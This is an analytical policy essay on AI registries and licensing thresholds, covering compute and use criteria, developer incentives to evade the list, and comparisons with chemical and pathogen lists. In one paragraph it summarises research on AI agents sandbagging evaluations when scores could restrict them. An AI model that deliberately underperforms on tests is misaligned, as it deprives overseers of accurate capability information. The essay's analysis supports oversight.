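They take another objection more seriously. Dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the leaders, and a high spending threshold would miss those companies. If Calder spent $500 million a year on research, it would stay off their list however good its model was at finding software flaws. They admit they have no very good answer to this. A spending threshold therefore works best for duties about the conduct of the largest companies, and a registry needs another criterion to catch dangerous models from smaller developers.

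### Intended use

A use criterion selects models or products by where they will operate. It works well for narrow products, because a simple program that sorts job applications may treat thousands of people unfairly even if it needs little compute. Officials can check the claimed use against contracts, advertising and what customers do with the product, which is why the EU's database of high-risk systems depends on this criterion.

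A criterion based on use works less well for general models, because developers can't foresee every use and customers may invent new ones after release. Legislators can define the uses broadly, but then the list may become too long to manage. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and business users of AI systems that affect people's access to services or jobs. The bill defined the decisions it covered so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the post.

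Some dangers also arise before anyone uses the model. If training gives a model a tendency to deceive people, its customers are badly placed to notice, and they may be the ones it deceives.

McKernon and colleagues combine criteria based on use with a compute threshold. Their example lowers the threshold to 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the general one, for models trained mainly on data from certain dangerous fields or shown to make dangerous work in those fields easier. The fields include nuclear technology, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replicating AI. Executive Order 14110 had used the same lower figure for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A developer knows what data it will use before training starts, so a criterion based on training data can be applied before most evidence of use is available. It could still miss a general model that learned the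 same biology from a small part of a huge dataset.

### Designation by an authority

Any automatic test will miss some models and include others needlessly, but an authority can add the missed ones by designation. Erben and colleagues say the EU's compute threshold doesn't have to be perfect, because the Commission can still list a model that falls below it. A small reasoning model like o1-mini is the obvious candidate for such a listing.

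Annex XIII of the AI Act lists factors for the Commission to consider, including training compute, the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results, and its number of registered users. Another factor is reach, meaning the model's impact on the EU market, which is presumed to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Reach can't be measured until after release, and it indicates how many people a failure might affect, not how likely a failure is. A popular but fairly weak model could therefore qualify more easily than a dangerous one with few users.

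The annex has no rule for weighing these factors against each other and won't have one for some time. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, describes an internal document from February in which the Commission postponed further rules on the criteria for designation. The Commission can still designate a model under the existing annex, but developers will find it hard to predict the result.

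Designation also depends on what officials know. Providers have no duty to notify the Commission of models below the automatic threshold, so it has to learn of them from its scientific panel, the press, users or its own tests. As a result, it usually designates such models after release. A company that expects designation can lobby against it, and an authority short of staff may prefer to leave a doubtful case alone. The EU AI Act reduces the risk of an unfair listing by letting a provider ask for reassessment, but outsiders who believe the Commission has wrongly left a model off have no equivalent procedure.

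### Who can change a threshold?

The largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, so raising a threshold tenfold keeps pace with them for only 17 to 20 months. Who can change the threshold, and how quickly, therefore matters a good deal.

| Scheme | Criterion | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP (a presumption), or designation | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council of member states objects |
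| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same two tests, but only large developers go on the list | The legislature |
| Executive Order 14409 | A classified score for cyber abilities | The Director of the NSA |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | The Secretary of Commerce |
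| The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (a bill) | More than 10^26 FLOP | Congress, on a proposal from the Secretary of Energy |

The Commission can change the European threshold by delegated act, without new legislation. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. Deciding whether to act has been the slow part. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's tasks for the year, but by April the Commission had not committed to a change.

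California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. The department can only advise legislators. If they accepted a proposal in autumn 2027, the new definition would normally take effect at the start of 2028, when the largest training runs might be four or five times the size they were when the department reported. The NSA Director can change the threshold faster than anyone else in the table, and need not tell the public.

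Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the EU's threshold twice a year and publishing the range it is likely to move within, so that developers can plan. They also consider setting it by formula, at a tenth of the largest known training run. The threshold would then update automatically, but developers could not be sure where it would be when they finished a model, and the leading laboratories could influence it by choosing what to reveal about their runs.

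### Why the right bar depends on the duty

A higher threshold for listing excludes more of the harmless models but also misses more of the dangerous ones. Whether it is worse to list a harmless model or to miss a dangerous one depends on the duties that come with listing.

Suppose that a model has a chance q of being dangerous. Listing a dangerous model gains B compared with leaving it off, and listing a harmless one costs C. The expected gain from listing is qB, and the expected cost is (1 − q)C. Listing is worthwhile when qB is greater than (1 − q)C, which rearranges to:

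q > C / (B + C)

These numbers are invented, and the units could be millions of dollars. For a disclosure duty, B is 20, because a warning helps officials prepare but doesn't stop the model, and C is 1, for some paperwork. The bar is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. For a licensing duty, B is 200, because the authority may prevent the harm altogether, and C is 50, for months of delay to a useful product. The bar is 50/250, or 20 per cent. The licence brings ten times the benefit but needs a higher bar because it costs fifty times as much when the model is harmless.

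| Chance that the model is dangerous | Net gain from disclosure | Net gain from licensing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | −0.6 | −45 |
| 10 per cent | +1.1 | −25 |
| 30 per cent | +5.3 | +25 |

The developer of a model with a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous should have to make disclosures but shouldn't need a licence. No single threshold can achieve this if one list triggers both duties. Suppose there are 100 such models, 10 of which would turn out to be dangerous. Disclosure from all of them is worth 110. A single threshold of 5 per cent secures this benefit but also subjects the models to licensing, at a net loss of 2,500. A single threshold of 20 per cent avoids that loss but gives up the 110, because officials learn nothing from the 100 developers. If the benefits and burdens of the two duties add up, the best single threshold is 51/271, or about 19 per cent. That is almost the threshold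 for licensing alone, so the registry would leave out most of the models it was meant to inform officials about.

The order of the bars depends on the numbers. If the harm that a licence could prevent (B) were worth more than 1,000 instead of 200, with the other numbers unchanged, the bar for licensing would fall below the one for disclosure. Much of the dispute over licensing is about the size of B. People who think a frontier model could cause a catastrophe will favour licensing even when the chance of danger is very low, unlike people who expect damage on the scale of ordinary cybercrime.

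The state laws' revenue tests also make more sense in these terms. Compliance is a smaller burden for a company that earns $500 million, which lowers C relative to B, even though the revenue doesn't make its model more dangerous. A legislature can therefore reasonably ask more of a large company than of a small one whose model is just as risky.

The formula leaves out several things. Officials can't observe q directly, so they have to infer it from compute, tests or the other criteria. The compute at which a model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous will also shift as training methods and defences improve. Danger comes in degrees too, and treating B as an average hides the difference between a model that would help petty criminals and one that could help start a pandemic. A cautious government may give irreversible harm more weight than the average does.

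Listing one model also affects the others. If an office has enough experts to examine 15 models, adding a sixteenth takes attention from the rest, so C rises with the length of the list. Erben and colleagues give this as one reason for moving the EU's threshold to 10^26, and it applies more strongly to duties that require officials to evaluate a model than to a form they can file and consult later. Forms also have a value that B doesn't capture, because what one developer reports can change the estimate of q for every similar model, including those that might need a licence. Finally, the formula treats the models as fixed, although developers who know the threshold can change what they build and what they find out about it.

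## How does one list for both purposes change what developers do?

A developer that knows the listing criterion can work out what it would cost to go on the list and what it would cost to stay off. Write d for the cost of the disclosure duties and L for the cost of the licensing duty, most of which is delay. Staying off costs a, which might be the price of redesigning the model or the sales lost by holding it back. If staying off is illegal, the developer also faces a chance p that officials will catch it and impose a penalty F, so its expected penalty is pF. Avoidance pays when:

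d + L > a + pF

Suppose disclosure costs Calder, the fictional developer, $0.5 million, avoiding the list costs $5 million, and a licence costs $40 million in delay. If the list brings only disclosure duties, L is zero and Calder complies even without a penalty, because avoiding the list would cost ten times as much as disclosure.

If the same list also requires a licence, joining it costs $40.5 million. Calder now complies only if the expected penalty exceeds $35.5 million. If officials catch half of all evaders, the penalty itself must exceed $71 million.

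| Cost of the licence (L) | Expected penalty needed (pF) | Penalty needed if officials catch half of evaders | Penalty needed if they catch a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None |
| $10 million | $5.5 million | $11 million | $55 million |
| $40 million | $35.5 million | $71 million | $355 million |

If the penalty for failing to register is too small, Calder will not register, and officials will receive neither the disclosure nor the licence application. Calder would have reported willingly if the list had required only disclosure.

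New York set its penalty for a filing duty: under the *Large frontier developer disclosure* section of the N.Y. General Business Law, a developer that doesn't file risks $1,000 a day. That may be enough to make a company send in its name and address, but the same penalty would deter almost nobody if the legislature later attached a licence to the list. It would take more than 194 years to reach $71 million, compared with 71 days at the $1 million a day in the senators' 2025 bill.

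A developer that lawfully stays below the threshold has broken no rule, so it faces no penalty. Its pF is zero however large F is, and avoiding the threshold saves it money whenever d + L exceeds a. In the example, d + L is $40.5 million and a is $5 million.

The example also assumes that developers lose something by staying off the list. Several large developers ignored the EU requirement to publish training-data summaries while the Commission could not fine them, even though that requirement did not come with a licensing duty. Adding a licensing duty makes such a requirement harder to enforce.

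A licensing requirement can discourage developers from reporting even before it is introduced. McKernon and colleagues say developers may not report to a registry because of the time it takes and because they are "avoiding further regulation". They say they don't intend their registry as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but the uses they suggest for it include enforcing licences, restricting access to powerful models and requiring off switches. Suppose reporting raises the chance of a later licence by r, so that the expected cost of reporting is d + rL. In the example, this exceeds $5 million once r is a little over 11 per cent. A developer that expects to need a licence whatever it reports does not have this reason to avoid reporting.

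### The theory of self-reporting

Economists have studied a similar choice in environmental and safety regulation, where companies often report their own violations. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds self-reporting to the standard model of law enforcement, in which officials catch only some offenders. Suppose an offender has a 50 per cent chance of paying a $20 million fine, an expected cost of $10 million. If the authority offers a guaranteed charge of slightly less than $10 million to those who report themselves, offenders prefer to report, and the charge deters the offence almost as well as the fine did.

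Kaplow and Shavell find two advantages in self-reporting. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to detect the people who come forward, and those people face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one, which benefits anyone who dislikes risk.

When one list serves both purposes, the cost of the licence becomes part of the cost of reporting. With the same fine and chance of detection, and with avoidance costing $5 million, Calder would accept a total cost of up to $15 million to go on the list. Disclosure costs $0.5 million, so the licence could cost up to $14.5 million. If the licence cost $40 million, Calder would not report.

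Raising the fine would restore the incentive to report, but the comparison with Kaplow and Shavell's offenders is imperfect. They analyse acts that harm other people, whereas many of the AI models on a list may be harmless. A fine also moves money from the offender to the state, while a delay keeps the product from customers and gives the state nothing. A government that raised the fine until developers accepted a slow licence would get its reports, but the public would still go without the products during the delay.

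### Staying under the threshold

Calder used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train its model. With a fifth less data, it would have used 9.6 × 10^25, just under the American threshold of 10^26. The model would have been somewhat weaker, but Calder could have made up for much of that in other ways.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several. A developer can give the model more computing time when it answers, use distillation to train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, or fine-tune the model, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pretraining. Even if the law counted that extra 1 per cent, Calder's total would be only about 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Officials would have no report on a model about as capable as the one they wanted to know about.

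Developers could use these methods to avoid the threshold, but that isn't evidence that any have done so. Developers use all three to save money or improve their products, so a model slightly under the threshold is not proof of evasion. Better evidence would be an unusual cluster of models just below 10^26 FLOP with few just above it. Outsiders can't reliably look for such a cluster without published compute figures, and the registry wouldn't help much because it would have no entries for models below the threshold.

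### Strategic ignorance

A developer can also avoid a duty by not finding out that it applies. Suppose a list covers models with a certain dangerous capability, and Calder thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that a thorough test would find it. If listing requires only disclosure, the test adds an expected $125,000 to Calder's costs, a quarter of the $0.5 million that disclosure costs. If listing also requires a licence, the test adds about $10.1 million. Calder will run the test only if the result is worth more to it than this expected cost plus the price of the test.

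Testing a model for dangers may well be worthwhile for its developer. A developer that knows about a danger can fix it before it causes a scandal or a lawsuit, and some customers will insist on seeing test results. But a licensing requirement makes ignorance more attractive, and ignorance would be lawful under the registry that McKernon and colleagues propose, because developers would report only the evaluations they had chosen to run.

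A law can instead require developers to run the test. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that a disclosure mandate can be "designed to generate information". Its example is a system's error rates for different groups of people, which the designer is well placed to calculate even if it has never done so. This works best when a bad result has little consequence for the developer. If a bad result would mean months of delay, a developer can run the required test with weak prompts and few attempts, and truthfully report that it found nothing.

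*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) models this problem formally. An AI agent has a capability that only it knows, and it chooses how well to perform on an evaluation, up to its true ability. If there is no chance that the score will become available to whoever later decides what the agent may do, the agent does its best. As that chance rises, the agent has more reason to hold back, even though the test hasn't changed. Researchers call this behaviour sandbagging. The result applies to developers only to the extent that they control how hard their testers try, which they do under most current laws.

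### Anthropic's thresholds

No country has yet attached a licence to a list of frontier models, so nobody can compare how the same developers behave with and without a licence. The closest evidence comes from a voluntary policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which set capability thresholds and specified the safeguards a model would need at each one. The company said it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold therefore both informed the public and restricted the company, much as a combined list would.

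In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that the company justified this partly on the grounds that the old policy had created perverse incentives. Reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that it had reached one, which could have given a misleading picture of the risk.

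The policy worked better at a lower threshold. Anthropic (2026) says in its announcement of the new version that it activated the safeguards for its third safety level in May 2025. These were mainly meant to stop models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. The company says it applied them as a precaution when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold. It also says the policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous requests and answers, and it describes the cost as reasonable.

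This roughly fits the inequality. When the consequences were manageable, Anthropic accepted them even in doubtful cases. When they might have included a long pause, it came to see them as a threat to honest assessment and removed them. But this is one company's experience, and Anthropic was defending a decision to weaken its commitments, so it had a reason to emphasize the old policy's faults. Williams and Freund don't report that it ever failed to declare a threshold it had reached. The case shows that the incentive exists and that a leading developer took it seriously, but not that a developer hid a danger.

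### Vaguer reporting

A developer that can't avoid the list can still describe its model vaguely. Instead of reporting that its model "finds exploitable flaws in common software more often than its predecessor", Calder could write that the model's security skills "have improved in line with industry trends". Both statements may be true, but only the first would lead an official to ask for a licence application. Vagueness is also hard to punish, because officials would have to prove that the developer knew more than it wrote.

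Economists have a theory of why companies might disclose anyway. The company with the best product reveals its quality so that buyers don't mistake it for an average one. Buyers then think less of the companies that haven't disclosed, so the next best does the same, until only the worst has nothing to gain by disclosing. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) explains that this process, known as unravelling, often stops partway in practice. Food companies with healthy products voluntarily add nutrition labels, while those with unhealthy products often don't. AI developers can likewise choose which benchmark results to put in a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and limits.

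*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI companies might have considerable leeway to manipulate what they share. It bases this on an analogy with banks, which tend to game the stress tests that regulators use to check whether they could survive a crisis, and not on observations of AI companies.

Legal risk discourages candour even when no licence is required. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) expects developers to be reluctant to disclose anything that may increase their legal exposure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop where participants similarly worried that, without legal protection, developers, evaluators and government bodies may have strong reasons to suppress information about a danger that has no remedy yet.

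Most of the evidence on what companies disclose doesn't concern AI developers. *Unmitigated?* (2026) examined the world's largest companies and found that most publicly acknowledge no AI risks, so outsiders can't tell a company that manages its risks quietly from one that doesn't manage them. Companies that disclose risks gain little credit and may attract criticism. These companies don't need an AI licence, so the study can't show how much worse a licensing requirement would make their reporting, but it suggests that d is larger than the cost of filling in a form.

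Licensing can also discourage vague reports. Under a disclosure duty, officials who receive a vague answer have to find out the truth themselves. A licensing authority can refuse the application until the developer supplies better evidence, so a developer with a safe model has good reason to be specific. Licensing therefore tends to produce fuller reports from developers that apply, but fewer reports overall, because some developers will avoid applying.

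### Keeping a model for internal use

A developer could avoid a duty that begins at public deployment by using the model only inside the company, for example to write software or design its next model. It would give up sales but keep the model's value as a tool, so the loss would be smaller for a company with plenty of internal work for the model.

Requiring a licence to deploy makes this choice more attractive. It can also lead to unplanned internal use, because a developer waiting for approval has a finished model that it can't yet offer to customers. The delay that makes up most of L is less of a burden if the company can use the model in the meantime. Officials might then know least about the models that developers' own staff work with most closely.

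A large developer can't escape New York's filing duty this way, because the duty also covers development, but could move the work to another state. Anthropic's new policy also covers internal models, but only those it decides could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Williams and Freund welcome the change but note that Anthropic still judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports.

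Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to keep a model private, such as the cost of running it for millions of users, so an unreleased model is weak evidence that its developer was avoiding a duty. For stronger evidence, officials would need the company's internal plans or a comparison of its behaviour before and after a licensing law took effect. That comparison is not yet possible.

### Lobbying over the criteria

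If listing costs Calder $0.5 million, it will not spend much to change the criterion. If listing costs $40.5 million, it could spend $20 million on lobbyists and still save money if they got its model exempted. The saving recurs with each new model, and several developers can share the cost of lobbying.

When one list serves both purposes, lobbying to avoid licensing also weakens disclosure. A company that wants to escape the licence will ask for a higher threshold, which would also end its duty to report. A developer that already has a licence may instead want a lower threshold, so that smaller rivals have to wait for a licence too.

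McKernon and colleagues cite AI companies' heavy spending on lobbying as a reason to keep the registry's requirements light. France and Germany want the EU to raise its threshold, even though crossing it doesn't trigger a licence requirement. Neither fact shows how much more companies would spend on lobbying if it did.

Under a voluntary policy, a company can change the criteria without lobbying anyone. Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model had reached it, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy replaces this and a higher threshold with a single one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. It no longer commits the company to that explanation, although its regular risk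 reports may include some of the same information. Williams and Freund don't claim that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid writing the explanation, but a legislature should still expect companies to ask for changes like this one.

A provider that asks the European Commission to exclude its model from the systemic-risk class may be tempted to understate the model's risk. The temptation would be much stronger if exclusion also meant the provider didn't need a licence. Anthropic's old policy created a similar incentive, because it let the company relax its safeguards if competitors weren't matching them. Williams and Freund think relying on this clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its model added little risk, even when it added a lot.

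### Gaming the licence's own tests

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, study whether a regulator can design a licence that developers have no reason to cheat. They consider a provider that pays a fee to enter the market and then earns an amount that depends on its service's test results. The regulator sees only how the service behaves on a limited sample, not the model's weights or training data. It has to set terms under which a provider that fails the standard can't expect to recover its fee, while one that meets the standard can expect a profit. If it succeeds, providers that fail the standard will choose not to enter the market.

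Singh and colleagues prove that such terms exist only for some standards. Apart from a technical condition, the requirement is that any random mixture of failing services also fails. A single pass mark for an average score meets this requirement, but a checklist may not.

Suppose a licence requires an average above 60 on each of two safety tests. Calder has one model that scores 90 and 40, and another that scores 40 and 90, so both fail. If Calder sends each query to one of the two at random, its service averages 65 on both tests and passes, although neither model has improved. If the regulator changes the terms to exclude the mixture, it also excludes an honest provider whose only model scores 65 on both. Singh and colleagues conclude that criteria that work well separately can fail when a regulator combines them.

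This warning is useful to a licensing office that wants to test for several dangers at once. But Singh and colleagues' experiments concern fairness and models' reliance on irrelevant cues, not dangerous capabilities. Their theory also assumes that a provider with a bad product stays out of the market, whereas a real developer may stay off the list and keep working.

A weak standard can also reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models two developers, one that builds a general model and one that fine-tunes it for a particular use. If the minimum standard is slightly below the level of safety they would have reached without it, the first developer may gain more from a product that only just passes, so safety falls. In the model, this cannot happen if the standard is at least as high as that level. A legislature that weakens a licence to make it more acceptable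 may therefore end up with less safety than it had before.

### Officials' reluctance to list

A combined list also changes what officials do. If listing only requires the developer to file a form, an official who suspects that a model is dangerous can list it to learn more. Listing a model by mistake then costs the developer $0.5 million in the example. If listing also requires a licence, the same mistake costs $40.5 million, and the developer has far more reason to sue or complain to a minister. A careful official will therefore wait for stronger evidence, but the disclosures that would provide it come only after the model is listed.

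Inconclusive tests make this worse. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the tests aren't enough to show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. An official could easily justify asking for information about a model in this zone, but would find it much harder to justify delaying its release for months.

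This prediction is based on officials' incentives. It can't be tested against the European Commission's record of designating models, because designation in the EU doesn't trigger a licensing requirement.

### How the public reads a listing

A name on New York's list will mean only that the state has received a form. If the same list also recorded licences, customers would have to check whether an entry meant "filed", "waiting" or "approved", and many wouldn't. *When Life Gives You AI* cites experiments in which buyers paid considerably more for products whose quality a credible outsider had verified. A developer whose customers mistake filing for verification could charge some of that premium without having passed any test.

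The confusion affects officials too. If a listed model causes harm, people may ask why the government approved it, even if the government had only recorded that the model existed. Officials who expect this blame have another reason to keep doubtful models off the list, although they most need to know about those models.

### When a developer wants to be on the list

Developers can also want to be listed, because investors and customers see a place on an official list of the most capable models as a sign that a company is at the frontier. If b is the value of that publicity, avoidance pays only when d + L − b exceeds a + pF. With b at $3 million, a place on a disclosure list is worth $2.5 million to Calder after its paperwork, and it may exaggerate its model's abilities to get on. Officials would then have to distinguish dangerous models from those with exaggerated abilities.

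With the licence added, the same $3 million makes little difference, because listing still costs $37.5 million, while avoiding it costs $5 million. The publicity matters more if the licence is quick to get, or if holding one lets a company sell to customers that its unlicensed rivals can't serve. *Unmitigated?* gives some reason to doubt that the effect is large, since companies that disclose AI risks seem to get little credit for it. But appearing on a government list of leading developers may impress investors more than admitting to a risk does.

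### When the prospect of a licence improves disclosure

Developers that need repeated approvals have a reason to be honest with the office that grants them. *Certified Safe* (2024) takes this argument from drug regulation, where a company's profits depend on a steady supply of new products, each needing approval. AI companies depend on new products even more, because rivals overtake a frontier model within about a year. If an authority catches a developer misleading it, later approvals may take longer and require more evidence, and the developer could quickly fall behind.

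This future loss works like an additional penalty. If G is its value, avoidance pays when d + L exceeds a + p(F + G). In the example, if officials catch half of all evaders, a G of more than $71 million would make Calder comply even if there were no fine. A leading developer could easily lose that much if its next model came out several months late.

The argument depends on officials having a fair chance of catching misconduct. *Certified Safe* points out that officials can detect large training runs with fairly simple measures, which makes it hard to build an unlicensed frontier model in secret. A half-hearted test or a vague sentence would be much harder to detect, so p may be high for hiding a model and low for hiding what it can do. The argument also depends on the developer expecting to return for further approvals, which a company close to bankruptcy or about to leave the market may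 not. The threat does not deter a developer that lawfully stays under the threshold, since it has done nothing the authority could later punish.

The prospect of licensing can also encourage disclosure, depending on what would trigger it. If legislators threaten to introduce licensing because companies are reporting too little, each company has some reason to report more, though it may leave the effort to its rivals. If they plan to introduce it once reports reveal a serious danger, a company that has found one has a reason not to report it. McKernon and colleagues' plan to add licences only when the evidence supports them is closer to the second case, so it would need penalties for false or careless reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* expects such penalties to lead developers to set up better internal reporting processes.

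## What do lists in other fields show?

Governments have kept lists of chemicals, pathogens and animals for decades. The duties attached to those lists range from annual reports to bans, so they offer a partial check on these predictions about AI developers. The most detailed evidence of people changing their behaviour to avoid a list comes from owners of pine forests in North Carolina.

| List | What goes on it | What listing brings |
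|---|---|---|
| US Toxics Release Inventory | Toxic chemicals, which a plant must report above set quantities | Annual public reports |
| EU Candidate List | Substances of very high concern | Duties to inform, and possibly a later ban on use without authorisation |
| US Select Agent list | Pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten health | No possession, use or transfer without approval |
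| US Endangered Species Act | Species in danger of extinction | A ban on harming the animals, which until September 2026 also restricted land use |

### A list that only requires reports

The Toxics Release Inventory is the closest of the four to a pure disclosure duty. GAO's *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes how it worked at the time. Facilities that made, processed or used any of 581 chemicals above certain thresholds reported each year how much they had released into the air, water or soil. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the figures in a public database. A plant didn't need the agency's consent for the releases it reported, although other laws might limit them.

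The thresholds are based on how much of a chemical a plant handles, not how much it releases. According to *Toxics Release Inventory*, a critical account from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, firms must report if they have at least ten employees and either make or process more than 25,000 pounds of a chemical in a year or use 10,000 pounds in some other way. A plant just above a threshold can therefore leave the inventory by using slightly less of the chemical.

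This can make the public totals misleading. Suppose that 100 plants each release 2,000 pounds of a solvent, 200,000 pounds in all. The next year every plant cuts its use and its releases by 5 per cent, which takes ten of them below the reporting threshold. The true total falls by 5 per cent, to 190,000 pounds. But only 90 plants report, so the total in the database falls by 14.5 per cent, to 171,000 pounds. About two-thirds of the apparent improvement comes from plants that have stopped reporting.

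Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know*, used data from Massachusetts to estimate how far reporting thresholds distort the conclusions people draw from the figures plants report. The direction of the distortion carries over to AI models, but its size does not, because the size depends on how many plants operate close to the threshold. If several developers cut their training runs to just under a compute threshold, a registry would show fewer frontier models, and a minister could mistake that for a slowdown.

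Comparing the totals over time can also understate the fall in releases, because the later totals cover more than the earlier ones. Bui notes in *Disclosure as a Regulatory Instrument for the Environment*, a study of the inventory's effect on makers of printed circuit boards, that the EPA has added chemicals and industries since reporting began in 1987. Anyone who wants to know whether publication made companies cleaner has to correct for both problems and work out what the plants would have done without publication.

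A plant at least had to use less of the chemical to leave the inventory. A model kept below a compute threshold may be almost as capable as one above it, so a shrinking AI registry would be even weaker evidence that the hazard had shrunk.

Publication may also influence companies in ways that a confidential registry can't. Neighbours can complain about a plant's releases, and investors who expect lawsuits or clean-up costs can sell the company's shares. With a closed AI registry, any pressure to improve would have to come from officials.

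Governments can also reduce what a disclosure list reveals without removing anyone from it. The EPA let qualifying facilities file a short form certifying that they didn't need to give the full details, and in December 2006 it made more facilities eligible. GAO warned that this could reduce the information available to many communities. But unlike an exemption, a short form still lets officials see which plants handle the chemical.

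### A list with a second step

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, deliberately connects information duties to a later ban. The process starts with the Candidate List, which the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) maintains. On 4 February 2026 the agency added n-hexane, a solvent, and bisphenol AF with its salts, which brought the list to 253 entries, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ECHA adds two hazardous chemicals to list of substances* (2026). Some entries cover groups of chemicals, so the list includes more than 253 chemicals.

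Listing a substance creates immediate duties, according to a summary by the inspection company V-Trust. If a product contains more than 0.1 per cent of a listed substance by weight, its supplier must tell customers how to use it safely. Consumers can ask whether a product contains a listed substance. Companies that make such products must also notify ECHA. None of these duties prohibits selling the product.

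The second step is the Authorisation List. Turkchem's *ECHA Lists Two More Substances as SVHC* (2026) explains that substances on the Candidate List may move to it later, and that companies can't then use them without applying for authorisation. A company that uses n-hexane therefore has to plan for the paperwork it owes now and the chance that it will need permission in a few years. Calder, the fictional developer, would have to do the same if it reported to an AI registry that might later be used for a licensing scheme.

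Candidate listing can also have consequences that the EU law doesn't attach to it. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *PRIO has been updated with information about new substances* (2026) reports that the agency classed the solvent n-hexane as a phase-out substance in PRIO, a tool that helps companies decide which chemicals to replace. The agency did so because n-hexane was on the Candidate List as a substance of comparable concern, although it met none of the tool's own phase-out criteria.

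Sweden's classification shows how a list with information duties can become a list of things to avoid, though it is advice and we can't tell from it how many companies have stopped using n-hexane. A hospital or a bank might likewise refuse to buy any AI model on a government register of high-risk models, even if the register recorded only that the developer had sent in a form. The lost sales would be part of the developer's cost of disclosure.

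Whether it is good for a company to stop using a listed substance depends on what it uses instead. The EU wants companies to replace dangerous substances, and a manufacturer that switches to a safer solvent has done what the law intended. But it may also switch to a close chemical relative that isn't listed yet. Listing related chemicals in one entry makes that harder. Grouping AI models into families would similarly make it harder for a developer to avoid a registry by slightly altering a model.

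The comparison between chemical lists and AI registries is weakest on how officials identify the hazard. N-hexane is the same molecule whoever makes it, so ECHA can study it once and list it for every company in Europe. Two AI models trained with the same amount of compute may have different abilities, so an official who has examined one can't assume the result holds for the other.

### A list of things nobody may hold without approval

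The Select Agent list is the closest of the four to a licence for frontier models, though it began as a narrower scheme. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* reports that in 1996 Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services to list biological agents and toxins that could threaten public health, and to set procedures for transferring them between laboratories and training for those who worked with them.

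After somebody sent anthrax spores through the US mail in autumn 2001, Congress passed two laws: the USA PATRIOT Act, which restricted who could have access to the listed agents, and a bioterrorism law in 2002. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* explains that the regulations now govern possession and use as well as transfer. A laboratory therefore needs approval to keep a listed pathogen even if it has no plans to send it anywhere.

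The legal test for listing is whether an agent has the potential to pose a severe threat to public health and safety, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. The Department of Agriculture keeps a parallel list for threats to animals, plants and their products, and both departments must review and republish their lists. Officials list agents by name, so a laboratory that orders a listed virus knows the virus is on the list and can't avoid the duty by declining to measure how dangerous it is.

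Even a list of names has gaps. The programme's rules cover genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* calls the programme's restriction to whole genomes a key limitation, which leaves out shorter sequences of concern. A per-model compute threshold has a similar gap because it misses combinations of smaller models.

*Pathogen Security*, a review of the stricter rules' effects on research, cites the scientists Casadevall and Relman, who argued that the rules might hinder necessary work on countermeasures and so leave society more vulnerable. Anderljung and colleagues have a similar worry about AI safety research.

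If that argument is right, the rules made research harder, but simply counting scientific papers before and after 2002 wouldn't test this well. The anthrax letters also led the government to spend far more on biodefence, so research could grow even as each project became slower and more expensive. Work on the most dangerous pathogens is slow for other reasons too. As its title indicates, *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations* treats the rules as only one of several constraints. Researchers in maximum-containment laboratories would have to work carefully in protective suits even without legislation.

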